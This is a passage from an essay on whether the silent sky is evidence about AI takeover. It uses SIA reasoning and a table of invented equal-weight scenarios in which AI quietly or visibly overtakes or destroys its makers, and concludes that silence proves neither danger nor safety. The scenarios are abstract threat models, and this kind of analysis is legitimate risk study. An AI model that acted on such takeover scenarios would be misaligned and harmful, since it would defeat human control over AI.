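Even under SIA, the silent sky does not point to an AI that takes over and spreads. If such an AI lay in our future, we would be the first civilisation in our part of the universe to get this far, and SIA counts against worlds with so few civilisations at our stage. Someone who accepts SIA should worry more about disasters that leave the sky silent, which could include Garrett's AI-driven war. But many people reject SIA. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) compared three rules of this kind and noted that at most one can be right.

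### How much the silence can tell us about overtaking

Setting SIA aside, a rough comparison shows how little the silence changes. The table starts by giving seven possibilities equal weights, which are invented, and then removes those we would probably have noticed in the sky.

| What usually happens | Does AI overtake or destroy its makers? | Before looking | After seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
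| Technical civilisations hardly ever arise | Unknown | 14% | 20% |
| Many arise, and their AI takes over and spreads visibly | Yes | 14% | 0% |
| Many arise, and their AI takes over and stays quiet | Yes | 14% | 20% |
| Many arise, and their AI destroys them and itself | Yes | 14% | 20% |
| Many arise, keep control of their AI and spread visibly | No | 14% | 0% |
| Many arise, keep control of their AI and stay quiet | No | 14% | 20% |
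| Many arise and destroy themselves without AI | No | 14% | 20% |

If many civilisations arise, the chance that AI usually overtakes or destroys them stays at 50 per cent after we find the sky silent, because silence rules out one case in which it does and one in which it doesn't. If machines are more likely than living things to cross interstellar space, as Garrett thinks, silence rules out more of the cases in which AI overtakes its makers, and so counts slightly against that outcome. For a reader who finds quiet AIs much more plausible than quiet people, silence counts in favour of it.

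The silent sky is not evidence that we are safe either. Lewis pointed out that intelligent life might arise on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ and still have just a one-in-ten chance of getting safely through the arrival of superhuman AI. With life that rare, the sky would look the same to us even if the chance were nine in ten.
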